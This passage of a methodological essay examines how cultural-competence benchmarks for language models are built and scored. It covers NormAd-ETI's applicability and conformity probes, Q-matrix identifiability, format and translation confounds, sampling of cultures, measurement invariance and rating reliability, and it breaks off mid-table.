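Answering therefore requires deciding both whether the norm applies to the action (applicability) and whether the action follows the norm (conformity). But the only question in the prompt is whether the action is acceptable, and the prompt doesn't explain whether "neither" means the norm is irrelevant or the case is unclear.

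The neutral label makes even less sense when the model gets only a country's name. For Maria's story, it gets "Peru" and nothing about clothes. The story was originally set in Austria, and in the version of the benchmark that Singh and colleagues used, a neutral item's prompt never names the story's original country. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answered "neither" when given the rule, "yes" when given the value and "no" when given only "Peru".

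Singh and colleagues tested five small open-weight models, with three to nine billion parameters, and two stronger commercial ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. They used seven forms of the question at each of three levels of context, for a total of 21 prompts.

| Form of the question | Answers available | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes, no, neither | Reproduce the benchmark's results |
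| "Neither" defined | Yes, no, neither | Check whether the label was unclear |
| All three answers defined | Yes, no, neither | Check whether a fuller definition works better |
| Vague clause about "neither" | Yes, no, neither | Measure the effect of permission to say "neither", without a definition |
| Four-way question | Relevant or not, combined with acceptable or not | Put both decisions into one answer |
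| Applicability probe | The norm bears on the action, or it does not | Test applicability alone |
| Conformity probe | Yes, no | Test conformity alone, on the 1,818 stories where the norm applies |

### Youden's J

For the two probes, Singh and colleagues report Youden's J, a statistic that W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

For applicability, sensitivity is the share of irrelevant norms that the model labels irrelevant, and specificity is the share of relevant norms that it labels relevant. Suppose a model correctly labels 70 of 100 irrelevant norms and 160 of 200 relevant ones. Its J is 0.7 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.5. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that guesses scores about 0.

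A model that calls every norm relevant also has a J of 0, because its sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1. Its accuracy on this benchmark would be 69.5 percent, which makes it look much better than it is. J avoids that problem, but it doesn't show which kind of error a model makes more often. On the conformity probe with only a country's name, GPT-5.6 Luna had a J of 0.568 and Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, had 0.606. Luna accepted 40.2 percent of violations and rejected 3.0 percent of proper behaviour, while Qwen3.5-4B accepted 19.3 percent of violations and rejected 20.0 percent of proper behaviour. An evaluator who reports J should also report both error rates.

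### What happened when the rule disappeared

The table gives averages over the seven models. Recall is the share of neutral items that a model answered with "neither".

| Measure | Rule | Country and value | Country only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original question | 0.784 | 0.612 | 0.546 |
| Recall of neutral items on the original question | 0.470 | 0.141 | 0.048 |
| Applicability J | 0.629 | 0.237 | 0.045 |
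| Conformity J | 0.876 | 0.679 | 0.534 |

When given only the country, the models were barely better than chance at judging applicability, though they could still judge conformity fairly well. The original score combines the two. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered about 94 percent of the yes and no items correctly but none of the 797 neutral ones, so its overall accuracy of 65.3 percent, the highest in this condition, understates how well it judged conformity.

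Most people would say that Peru's norms are relevant to how a guest greets a host, and the benchmark would mark them wrong, so Gemini should not be blamed for those 797 answers. The fall in conformity is better evidence about the models, because without the rule they have to rely on what they know about the country. But nobody has measured how well people do when given only the country's name.

### Why rewording did not solve the problem

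Defining a label should fix the errors if its unclear meaning is the only problem. Singh and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to answer "neither" if the norm did not apply. This rule raised neutral recall by 0.333 but lowered accuracy on the yes and no items by 0.130. A vague clause that gave no definition raised recall by 0.19, so much of the gain did not require a definition.

| Wording | Neutral recall, with rule | Yes/no accuracy, with rule | Neutral recall, country only | Yes/no accuracy, country only |
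|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Vague clause | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| "Neither" defined | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| All three defined | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Four-way question | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.36 |

Defining all three answers worked much better than defining one. When the prompt included the rule, defining all three raised neutral recall to 0.73 without hurting performance on the other items, so anyone reusing the benchmark with its rules should probably use that wording. The definitions had almost no effect when the prompt gave only a country, because they don't supply the missing rule.

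The four-way question mostly made the models more likely to answer "irrelevant", whether or not the norm applied. Recall was 0.69, but the models also called the norm irrelevant in 59 percent of the stories where it applied, so J was only 0.69 − 0.59, or 0.10.

### Checking the separate probes

An evaluation can instead ask about applicability and conformity in separate questions, but the answers to either question may still depend on both. Singh and colleagues checked this with the stories labelled yes and no. The norm applies in all of these stories, so a model that judges only applicability should call it irrelevant equally often in both groups.

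The two commercial models passed when they had the rule, with differences of less than one percentage point. The five small models called the rule irrelevant an average of 37.8 percentage points more often when the character had broken it. For Gemma-4B, a small Google model, the rates work out at roughly 10 percent of the stories labelled yes and 66 percent of those labelled no, where the character broke the rule. In one story labelled no, Alice arrives ten minutes late and the rule is to arrive within the agreed time. The rule applies, since she broke it. If a model calls it irrelevant, its judgement of her behaviour has determined its answer about whether the rule applies.

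Individual models varied widely around the average. Two Qwen models had gaps of 6.2 and 11.4 points, while the other three models had gaps of 55 to 60. When Gemma-4B wrote a short rationale before answering, its gap fell from 56.0 to 15.2 points, although the researchers also changed the software that ran it. The researchers suggest that small models may not represent the two ideas separately, but don't claim to have shown this. The gap also changed sharply with the wording of the probe, so some of the models may have misunderstood the question.

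A small gap isn't always reassuring either. When the small models were given only a country's name, their average gap was 2.2 points, but they called between 49 and 99 percent of the applicable norms irrelevant. If a model calls nearly all of them irrelevant, its results for the two groups of stories can't differ much.

Singh and colleagues recommend reporting applicability, conformity and the gap separately rather than combined into one score. The advice seems sound, though the evidence for it comes from one benchmark and seven models, only two of them strong. They also relied on the benchmark's own labels without having people check them. We can't tell from their results how many other cultural benchmarks have the same fault, but the check is easy enough to try on any of them.

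### A table of items and abilities

Educational testers have a general tool for finding such faults, called a Q-matrix. This table has a row for each item, a column for each ability, and a mark wherever an item requires an ability. Here is one for a six-item test about tipping in Tokyo.

| Item | Link a district to its city | Know Tokyo's tipping customs | Write formal Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
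| 1. Say whether passengers tip taxi drivers in Tokyo | | ✓ | |
| 2. Say whether diners tip in Tokyo restaurants | | ✓ | |
| 3. Advise a user on tipping a driver in Shinjuku | ✓ | ✓ | |
| 4. Advise a user on tipping in a Shinjuku restaurant | ✓ | ✓ | |
| 5. Write a formal note in Japanese about tipping in Tokyo | | ✓ | ✓ |
| 6. Write a formal note in Japanese about tipping in Shinjuku | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

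A common model for such tables, known as DINA, assumes that an item requires all of its marked abilities. A test-taker who has them all answers correctly except for an occasional slip, and one who lacks any of them succeeds only by guessing. So the probability of a correct answer is

1 − slip, for a test-taker with every required ability, and

guess, for everyone else.

Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying (2013), in *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification*, give a way to find out which combinations of abilities a test can distinguish. The evaluator lists every possible combination (eight for three abilities), works out which items a test-taker with each combination would get right without slips or guesses, and groups the combinations that give identical results.

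| Abilities the model has | Items it gets right |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| District only | None |
| Formal Japanese only | None |
| District and formal Japanese | None |
| Customs only | 1, 2 |
| Customs and district | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Customs and formal Japanese | 1, 2, 5 |
| All three | All six |

The test can always show whether a model knows the customs, but it can show whether the model has the other two abilities only if the model knows the customs. A model that fails every item might have none of the three abilities or might lack only knowledge of the customs, and more questions of the same types would not show which.

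Statistical software will often assign a test-taker one combination of skills even when the responses can't distinguish it from another. The result then depends on what the analyst assumed about how common each combination is. Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying note that in a much-analysed test of subtracting fractions, people who got every item wrong were often classified as having most of the skills.

Under this model, a test can separate all the combinations only if each ability has at least one item that requires it alone. In the tipping test, the evaluator could replace item 2 with a request to put a supplied note into formal Japanese, and item 4 with a question about which city Shinjuku is in. All eight combinations then give different results. If the slip and guess rates are unknown, each ability must also be required by at least three items, according to *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition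 for the Identifiability and Estimability* (2017). The revised test meets that requirement too.

Real tests vary in how many of their items require only one ability. *Identifiability of Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnostic Models* (2026) describes the fractions test, which covers eight abilities but has only 3 single-ability items out of 20. An English grammar examination with 28 items and three abilities does much better, with at least three single-ability items for each ability.

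A single-ability item can change the ability it isolates. A model may know that Shinjuku is in Tokyo when asked, yet fail to use that fact when a user wants advice about a taxi. If models often pass item 1 and the new item 4 but fail item 3, the table is missing the ability to use a clue without being prompted to. The evaluator should add that ability instead of treating the failures as slips.

The marks must also reflect what a model has to do to answer correctly, which may be less than the designer intended. In NormAd-ETI, a model that assumes every norm applies gets a story labelled yes right by judging conformity alone, even though the story seems to require judging applicability too. Only the neutral items test applicability, and nobody could answer those in the country-only condition.

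### Estimating many abilities at once

With enough models and items, researchers can use a Q-matrix, a table of the abilities each item requires, to estimate abilities that no single item isolates. In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) estimated 35 mathematical abilities, such as working with polynomials or diagnosing errors. They tested 41 models on 748 questions from MMLU, 1,351 from MMLU-Pro and 500 from MATH. A language model filled in the table, and experts checked a tenth of the labels. A statistical model then estimated each language model's abilities from its right and wrong answers, allowing for the difficulty of the questions.

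If the estimates measure real abilities, a model that is good at polynomials on one benchmark should be good at them on another. Only 19 of the 35 abilities had more than ten questions in all three benchmarks. For 14 of those 19, the models' rankings correlated above 0.5 between every pair of benchmarks, and the median correlation was 0.66.

That is moderately consistent, but the consistency may have little to do with polynomials. The 41 models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-5.1, and a much stronger model will rank higher on almost any mathematical ability. A better test would also correlate the polynomial estimates from one benchmark with, say, the probability estimates from the other. If that correlation were about as high as the one between the two sets of polynomial estimates, the estimates would mostly reflect general strength. Zhang, Gong and colleagues report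 no such comparison.

Their labels are also doubtful. No question in the three benchmarks was labelled "procedure execution", which means carrying out computational steps accurately, while about 60 percent or more of the questions in each were labelled "synthesis and evaluation". It is hard to believe that none of the 2,599 mathematics questions requires a calculation, so the labelling is probably wrong.

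Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked their labels more closely in *SkillEval*. They estimated 100 skills for 3,811 models from 9,523 questions, using GPT-4o mini to propose the skills. Three annotators with engineering degrees then judged 780 question-skill pairs. For 83.6 percent of the pairs, a majority agreed that the question required the skill. The annotators saw only skills that GPT-4o mini had listed, so they couldn't report any it had missed.

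When Arda and colleagues repeated the estimation from different random starting points, the skill estimates had an average correlation of 0.96. This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but every run used the same table, so a wrong label would affect them all in the same way. The estimates' correlation of 0.73 with the models' accuracy on held-out questions is better evidence.

Responses can also help correct the table. In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) grouped 903 difficult mathematics problems into 28 abilities by the similarity of their text, then revised the groups using the answers of 2,765 models. Someone still has to read the revised groups, because items can be statistically related for reasons unrelated to the named ability.

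Most evaluators of cultural competence will not have thousands of models or questions. For them, a Q-matrix is mainly useful before they write the test, because it shows which abilities have no item that tests them alone.

The table is worth using even when a judge could read each wrong answer and name the cause, because a matched pair of questions gives firmer evidence of a cause than anyone's reading of a single failure. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) used a language model to sort failures into categories and compared its decisions with those of two other models and native speakers of 11 languages. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.85 to 0.93 with the first model on whether an answer was right, but only 0.05 to 0.35 on why it was wrong. Half of the failures fitted more than one category, so the most common cause depended on the order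 in which the classifier checked the categories.

### Controls for unwanted demands

A test item may accidentally require abilities that the evaluator didn't mean to test. For example, a question about wedding customs may also require the model to follow a strict output format, read a particular language or know other facts. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed used structured formats such as JSON, which puts each piece of an answer in a named field. They advise testing these extra skills separately, allowing retries when a model gets only the format wrong, and checking any program that extracts answers from responses.

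*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) shows how to isolate the effect of format. Fan gave models 100 hard mathematics problems with three sets of instructions: a short request to think step by step, a long request for the same analysis in JSON, and an equally detailed request in ordinary prose. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, scored 88.7 percent with the short request, 80.7 percent with detailed prose and 52.5 percent with JSON. The longer instructions therefore lowered the score by 8 points, and the JSON format lowered it by another 28. Without the prose version, Fan would have attributed the whole 36-point drop to JSON.

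Much of Haiku's loss came from running out of space before it finished. When it reasoned freely and formatted the answer afterwards, it recovered about 80 percent of that loss. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89 percent in all three versions. Fan also found little effect on easy problems, and cites research that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Format is therefore most likely to distort a comparison between a weak model and a strong one on difficult questions. It is safest to let every model answer without a required format and extract the result in a separate step.

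A question can test a model's command of a language as well as its knowledge of the subject. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of questions about Japanese etiquette correctly in English and 60 percent in Japanese. To check whether weak Japanese explains the difference, the evaluator can give it reading questions of similar length and difficulty in both languages, on subjects unrelated to culture. If its score drops by 20 points there too, weak Japanese is probably the explanation. If it drops by only 5, something else is contributing. Both versions of the etiquette questions should name the country, because the language of a question can itself suggest where the user lives.

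An evaluator can control for background knowledge by supplying the facts. NormAd-ETI does this in the condition that includes the rule. On the conformity probe, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.964 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 0.965 when given the rule. With only the country's name, Luna scored 0.568 and Gemini 0.878. The two models are equally good at applying a rule they are given, so the gap without the rule probably comes from differences in their knowledge of each country's customs, or in how readily they use it.

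Evaluators can instead ask about the facts first and score the main question only where the model got the facts right, as in the Manhattan test. This makes models harder to compare. If one model answers correctly about 20 customs and another about 90, they are scored on different sets of questions, and the 20 are likely to be the best-known customs. Evaluators should report how many items they excluded for each model, or compare the models only on customs that both got right.

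### Publishing results for each item

Outsiders can find these faults only if they can see the items and each model's answers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, argue that benchmark builders should routinely publish both. As one example, they examined 1,000 questions from BabiQA, a test of simple deduction. A typical question gives two facts, that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and the model must say what Emily is afraid of.

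If the questions all measured deduction, the same models should tend to do well on all of them. Jiang and colleagues instead found that the questions fell into three clusters, depending on the animal in the correct answer. Some models apparently favoured certain animals, perhaps because fearing a wolf is more plausible than fearing a mouse. An average score for each model would not have shown this.

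A simpler check is to compare models' results on each item with their results on the rest of the test. Among 567 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Jiang and colleagues found some on which the models that did best overall did worse than the others. Such a question may have a wrong answer key, be ambiguously worded or require a skill it wasn't meant to test. This comparison only identifies the question as suspicious, so a person still has to read it. To make such checks easier, they built OpenEval, a repository with more than 225,000 items from 64 datasets and over eight million scored responses.

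The main objection to publishing questions is that they end up in training data, and later models can then score well by having memorized the answers. Some researchers would encrypt benchmarks for that reason. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy favours whoever already has the data, and that item-level results help others detect memorized questions. Their reply is stronger for questions that are already public than for new ones. A cultural benchmark may depend on a few dozen experts, so its builders can't easily replace a question once models have memorized it.

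The builders could meet much of the objection by publishing some questions in full and, for the others, only the abilities required, the correct answer and each model's score. In the BabiQA case, the scores and the answer words would have been enough to expose the pattern.

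## Covering enough cultures, topics and languages

An item can test exactly one ability and still cover only one custom in one place. A score for norm adherence covers only the norms, groups and languages that the evaluator included, so the choice of items is part of the indicator's definition. In GYROval, the test of value orientation by Didenko and colleagues, 20 models chose the option that counted towards the score an average of 75.6 percent of the time in scenarios about family and 54.9 percent of the time in scenarios about science. Two evaluators who favoured different themes would therefore describe the same models quite differently.

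### A vocabulary of culture

To sample topics, an evaluator needs a list of them. Dev and colleagues provide one, which they call a vocabulary of culture. It has three domains and 13 topics, and each topic has narrower facets.

| Domain | Topics | Some of the facets |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural production (what people make) | Fashion or style; cuisines; architectural spaces; performance and art | Hairstyles, markets, folklore |
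| Behaviour and practices (what people do) | Rituals and social practices; events; sports | Rites of passage, funerals, games |
| Knowledge and values (what people think, believe or know) | Values; norms; history; important figures; communication; beliefs | Laws, founding myths, idioms, deities |

Dev and colleagues reconciled their lists from existing benchmarks and the social sciences, and used a language model to suggest subcategories. Some of the paper's own authors, from several disciplines, reviewed the draft. Dev and colleagues describe the vocabulary as illustrative. It has no separate topics for health, work or transport, so a question about whether to contradict a doctor would have to go under norms or beliefs.

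The list also doesn't determine how many questions each topic should have. Equal numbers would give sports as much weight as norms, which makes little sense for an assistant that drafts messages at work.

### Where the answers come from

Each question also needs a reliable answer. Dev and colleagues discuss three sources of cultural knowledge, which differ in coverage, cost and bias.

| Source | Coverage | Cost | Likely bias |
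|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge bases such as Wikidata | Many countries and languages | Low | Gaps for cultures with little material online |
| Answers from language models | Some knowledge that databases lack | Low at first, but experts must check it | Invented facts and stereotypes |
| Work with communities | Local customs that nobody has put online | High | The views of whoever takes part |

In *MAKIEVAL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, in 13 languages, for short texts on subjects such as a person from China having dinner. A language model picked out the dishes, and a program matched them to Wikidata, a knowledge base in which Peking duck has the same identifier in every language. The program could then calculate what share of the dishes came from the country in the prompt, and nobody had to translate or label anything.

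The method covered 19 countries and regions but only six topics: food, drinks, clothing, books, music and transport. These all involve things with names, which a database is much more likely to record than how long a guest should wait before starting to eat. The results also leave out Hausa and Yoruba, which Zhao and colleagues set aside because the open models wrote such poor text in them.

Language models can suggest norms that databases lack, but they tend to make societies look too similar. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared four models' estimates with survey results for 150 scenarios. After a correction for sampling noise in the survey, the estimates varied between societies only 47 to 54 percent as much as people's answers did. If an evaluator used such estimates as the answer key, a model that made the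 same errors would get full marks.

Community work avoids this problem but needs many people. Didenko and colleagues note that BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge, used five annotators per question across 16 countries, and that more than 350 researchers contributed to another benchmark, Global PIQA. Dev and colleagues recommend combining the sources. A sensible way to do this is to take named things from a database, have a model propose customs, and pay local people to correct the proposals and add what the database and model missed.

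### How many items a score needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to cover all 13 topics with Dev and colleagues' 11 indicators in 20 cultures. That makes 2,860 combinations, or cells. With 30 items in each, the test needs

13 × 11 × 20 × 30 = 85,800 items.

Even this enormous test would give poor information about any one cell. If a model gets a proportion *p* of *n* independent items right, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly

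1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

If a model scores 50 percent on 30 items, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, so its true success rate on questions of that kind could be anywhere from 32 to 68 percent.

The margin is even larger if the items overlap. Suppose the 30 items cover six customs, each asked about in five ways, and a model that knows a custom gets all five versions right. The cell then has about six independent observations, and the margin is 40 points.

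The evaluator can drop cells that make no sense. Questions for scope resolution and global diversity name no country, so they don't need a separate set for each culture. Removing the duplicates reduces the total to 70,980, which is still far too many. The table shows some better options.

| Plan | Items | What the evaluator can report | Margin at a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 items in every cell | 85,800 | Each cell | 18 points |
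| 96 items in every cell | 274,560 | Each cell | 10 points |
| One item in every cell | 2,860 | Each culture, from 143 items | 8 points |
| One item in every cell | 2,860 | Each indicator, from 260 items | 6 points |
| One indicator, two topics, three cultures, 96 items per cell | 576 | Each of six cells | 10 points |

GYROval has one item for each combination of seven themes, such as family and work, four roles, and eight facets of values, such as autonomy and scepticism, which makes 224 items. The roles are giving advice, acting as an agent, choosing for someone and judging someone's behaviour. The result for a single combination doesn't mean much, but each role has 28 items on each of the test's two value scales, so the averages for roles are usable. Most models answered every item 30 times, but the repetition added almost nothing because their answers hardly varied. Didenko and colleagues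 therefore treat the roughly 6,750 responses per model as about 224 observations.

This design can't show how a model's performance varies by topic within one culture. A model might answer most questions about Japanese food correctly and most about Japanese funerals incorrectly, but one item on each topic would not reveal the difference.

Another option is to let cells borrow information from each other through a statistical model. Suppose a model scores 50 percent in one cell, the average for that indicator is 70 percent, and the true scores of its cells typically differ from the average by 10 points. The standard error of a cell with 30 items is about 9 points. The pooled estimate is

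weight × 50 + (1 − weight) × 70, where weight = 10² ÷ (10² + 9²), or about 0.55.

This gives about 59 percent, with a margin of 13 points instead of 18. But pooling pulls every cell's score towards the average, including the score for a culture the model really does handle badly. An evaluator looking for neglected cultures should also report the raw scores.

The easiest solution is to make a narrower claim. With 576 items, an evaluator could report on norm adherence at meals and at funerals in Brazil, Japan and Nigeria. The name of the score should then include those settings and countries.

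### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

The "20 cultures" in a plan like this are usually 20 countries. *InsideOut* (2025), a study of bias in interview scripts written by models, picked two countries at random from each of five continents. It justifies using countries partly because this is common practice in social science and AI research. A better reason, for topics such as the legal drinking age, is that governments decide them. Countries are a poor unit for topics that governments don't decide, such as funeral rites.

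Anthropologists object to treating borders as cultural boundaries, and some benchmarks use even coarser groups. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that SeaExam puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label and that LLM-GLOBE treats Arabic as "Middle Eastern culture". Language is also a weak substitute for country. In *CULEMO* (2025), a test of how well models understand emotions across cultures, GPT-4's accuracy rose by 21 points in Hindi when the prompt also named the country, but by only 1 point in Spanish.

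Dividing cultures into smaller groups quickly increases the number of test items needed. *Common to Whom?* divides India into five regions and concludes that everyday customs there are regional, not national. It also acknowledges that religion, caste, gender and city or village life may divide people within a region. Five regions, four religions and two kinds of settlement would make 40 groups. At 30 items per group, a single indicator on a single topic would need 1,200 items for India alone. It is reasonable to stop dividing when a further division would no longer change a good answer. For example, Hindu and Christian families in Kerala might want the same advice on greeting a teacher but would want different advice on a wedding.

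### Customs that change and questions with several answers

Answer keys also go out of date. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compares models with the latest wave of the World Values Survey, and acknowledges that the answers date from 2017 to 2022, depending on the country. A model that describes current opinion correctly could lose marks against a survey from 2017. Dev and colleagues warn that, because people contest the norms of their own communities, a test that rewards only the dominant norm may help entrench it. Recording each item's date, place and source lets evaluators recheck old items and critics see whose norms the key contains.

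Some questions have more than one right answer, such as whether to bring food or money to a funeral in a town where families do both. The evaluator can accept both answers or instead ask the model how common or acceptable each practice is. The study of everyday norms does something similar, comparing each model's estimate for a society with the survey average on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. But a society divided between strong approval and strong disapproval can have the same average as one where nobody minds, so comparing the full distribution of answers is safer where survey data allow it.

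### Whether an item measures the same thing in every language

Evaluators often want to compare scores between languages or groups. This requires measurement invariance, which means that the items relate to the ability in the same way in each group. To compare averages, both the loading and the baseline in the earlier equation for a test answer must be the same in each group. An equal loading means that an increase in ability raises the score equally, and if the baseline is also equal, equal ability produces equal scores.

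When an item fails this requirement, psychologists call it differential item functioning. The item is harder or easier for one group than for another of equal ability. Translation can easily cause this. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) reports a moral question in which the English "Wrong" became the French "Faux", which means factually false.

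Suppose an etiquette test has ten questions, and a model has an 80 percent chance of answering each one correctly in either language. In the French version, one question contains the "Faux" mistake, and the model's chance on it falls to 20 percent. The expected scores are

English: 10 × 0.8 = 8.0

French: 9 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 7.4.

The model scores 6 points lower in French, although its knowledge of etiquette is the same and its comprehension of French is just as good. Three such questions would produce a gap of 18 points.

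An evaluator can find the faulty question by using the other nine as anchors, which are items assumed to work equally well in both languages. The model does equally well on the anchors in both languages, so its ability is the same in both, and its different result on the tenth question points to a fault in that question. If clumsy translation had made all ten questions harder by the same amount, the results would look the same as if the model were weak in French.

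### What tests of translated benchmarks have found

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used anchors to check two translated benchmarks. They gave about 100 models a set of mathematics problems in 11 languages and a broad test of knowledge, Global MMLU, in seven. They assumed that

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)),

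and estimated every item's difficulty in each language. For anchors, they used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages.

Of the remaining items, an average of 48.3 percent in mathematics and 31.8 percent in Global MMLU were significantly harder or easier than in English. Swahili had the highest rate in Global MMLU, at 69 percent. For affected items, the chance of a correct answer changed by roughly 38 percentage points. Dhar and colleagues suggest retranslating or removing these items individually instead of dropping a language.

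The figures show that an overall score can hide many unstable items, but they don't show that all these items are badly translated. A model's training text on some subjects may be mostly in English, which would make those questions harder in Swahili even with a perfect translation. The method also depends on the anchors, and it would miss a problem that affected every item equally. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so stronger ones may show smaller shifts.

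Sometimes a fault in the test text is obvious from the scores. In one round of the tests in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, all twelve models scored zero in Chinese, though Chinese accuracy was 30.6 percent in the other rounds. The Chinese text had lost information needed to reach the reference answer. A reviewer checked one model response and judged that it had solved the problem as written.

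Most translation errors do less damage. Thellmann and colleagues estimate that an error lowers accuracy on an item by about 6 to 8 points, and that errors affect models' scores more than their ranking. They used language models to find the errors, and even the best of these, GPT-5.2, agreed only moderately with professional translators about where the errors were.

Translation can also make a test too easy. According to *Recovered in Translation* (2026), translating a question separately from its answer options can give away the answer through grammatical gender. If a Spanish question ends with a feminine article and only one option is a feminine noun, a model can choose it from grammar alone. Scores also depend on the translator. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), 25 models averaged 94.1 percent on human translations of a reading test and 97.7 percent on a language model's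 translations of the same questions. They averaged 98.8 percent in English, so replacing the human translations removed most of the apparent gap between languages.

Even a well-translated test may not measure local knowledge. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues used 29 models to compare translated versions of MMLU with tests originally written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. When the translated and native tests covered a shared curriculum, they ranked models similarly, with a rank correlation as high as 0.89. For facts about Sweden, the correlation was 0.51, and the translated score added no significant information once the researchers controlled for model size and language skill. The Swedish test was the only one with open-ended answers, so its format may explain part of the difference.

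Indicators of stereotype avoidance can also be misread when they are translated. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, translated 362 English items into seven languages and measured how strongly ten fairly small models preferred the stereotyped version of a sentence. The average preference was weaker than in English for all 70 combinations of model and language, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the models are fairer in those languages.

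Kumar then looked at individual items. A model's score on an English item correlated at only 0.23 with its score on the translation, compared with 0.48 with its score on a reworded English version. Unreliable scores probably don't explain the low correlation, at least in Hindi, where scores on an item and its rewording correlated at 0.84. The models generally had equally strong preferences in the other languages, but on different items. The lower averages may therefore mean only that the models hold different stereotypes in those languages, which a test written in English would miss.

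Scoring can introduce the same problem even if the questions are sound. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) generated customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian with identical settings and found that language-model judges scored them inconsistently across the languages. They attribute this to the judges, but the dialogues could also differ in quality despite the identical settings, for example if the generating model writes better Finnish than Estonian.

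### GYROval and the dispute over invariance

Didenko and colleagues gave 11 of their 20 models a Russian translation of the same items. The models ranked similarly in the two languages, with a correlation of 0.90 on the scale from obedient to emancipative values and 0.79 on the scale from sacred to secular ones. Scores differed between the languages by about 3 points out of 100 on average, and by 7 at most. Didenko and colleagues conclude that the ranking is fairly stable but explicitly reject measurement invariance.

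Didenko and colleagues' evidence on this is mixed. They report differences of more than 20 points between themes and between roles, but each theme and role has its own items, so the differences could come from the items. A model may also really favour different values at home and in a laboratory. Only the Russian comparison holds the items constant, and none of its shifts for individual models was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The comparison could have missed small shifts, though, because each scale has only 112 items, and Didenko and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,000.

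Researchers who survey people disagree about whether to require invariance. Christian Welzel, who created the survey index behind GYROval's emancipative scale, and several others argue that the strict requirement is excessive. Meuleman and colleagues reply that ignoring violations distorts the conclusions. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Sokolov which found that Welzel's index fails the invariance test across countries, except for its "pro-choice" component. There is therefore little reason to assume that a benchmark based on the index is invariant.

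How much invariance an evaluator needs depends on the claim.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Model A does better than model B in Japanese | The Japanese items measure the same ability in both models |
| Model A does better than model B in English and in Japanese | The items measure the same ability in both models, in each language |
| Model A does better in English than in Japanese | The two versions have the same loadings and baselines |
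| Model A knows more about Brazil than about Japan | The questions about the two countries are equally hard |

Even a comparison within one language can be misleading. Sühr and colleagues point out that training a model on legal questions may raise its score on a general test without making it more generally intelligent. Similarly, a model trained on etiquette quizzes could score higher than another model on norm adherence and still write worse messages.

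Comparing Brazil and Japan is hardest because questions about different customs are not translations of each other. In *EuraGovExam* (2026), which uses real civil service exams, Gemini 3 Pro scored 96.1 percent on Taiwan's questions and 31.3 percent on Japan's. On average, the 28 models tested also did best on Taiwan's exams and worst on Japan's, so Japan's exams may be harder.

Asking local people the same questions would help in comparing a model's scores across countries, though GYROval and many other tests have no such baseline. Suppose a model scores 70 percent on questions about Brazil and 70 percent on questions about Japan, while Brazilians average 90 percent on the Brazil questions and Japanese people average 70 percent on the Japan questions. The model is then level with local people in Japan and 20 points behind them in Brazil.

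## Measuring how stable the scores are

A model that scores 20 points below local people on questions about Brazil might score only 5 points below them if the evaluator reworded the instructions. To measure how much changes like this affect a score, the evaluator has to repeat the test, changing one thing at a time.

| Source of error | Repetition that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Repeated sampling, because models choose their words partly at random | Ask the same question again in exactly the same words |
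| Prompt wording | Ask the question in several ways that mean the same thing |
| Choice of items | Test the same ability with a second set of questions |
| Human raters | Have several people score the same responses |
| Model judges | Have several models score the same responses, and reword their instructions |

### Why rerunning one prompt is not enough

Many researchers run one prompt several times with one model judge and report how closely the scores match. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses simulated data to show how this can mislead. In the simulation, 120 people learning English each write to a professor to ask for more time. Three model judges score every request from 0 to 5, five times under each of four wordings of the instructions.

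When the judge and the wording stayed the same, the five runs agreed almost perfectly, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But another judge or wording would have been just as reasonable, and when Kishore counted those choices as sources of error, the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74.

The calculation comes from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and others developed to divide error among several causes. In Kishore's data, real differences between the requests have a variance of 1.089. Wordings that rank the requests differently add 0.052, judges that rank them differently add 0.154, particular combinations of wording and judge add 0.072, and reruns add 0.108. So

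reliability = 1.089 ÷ (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108) = 0.74.

Averaging over more wordings, judges or runs divides the matching error terms.

| Plan | Ratings per request | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
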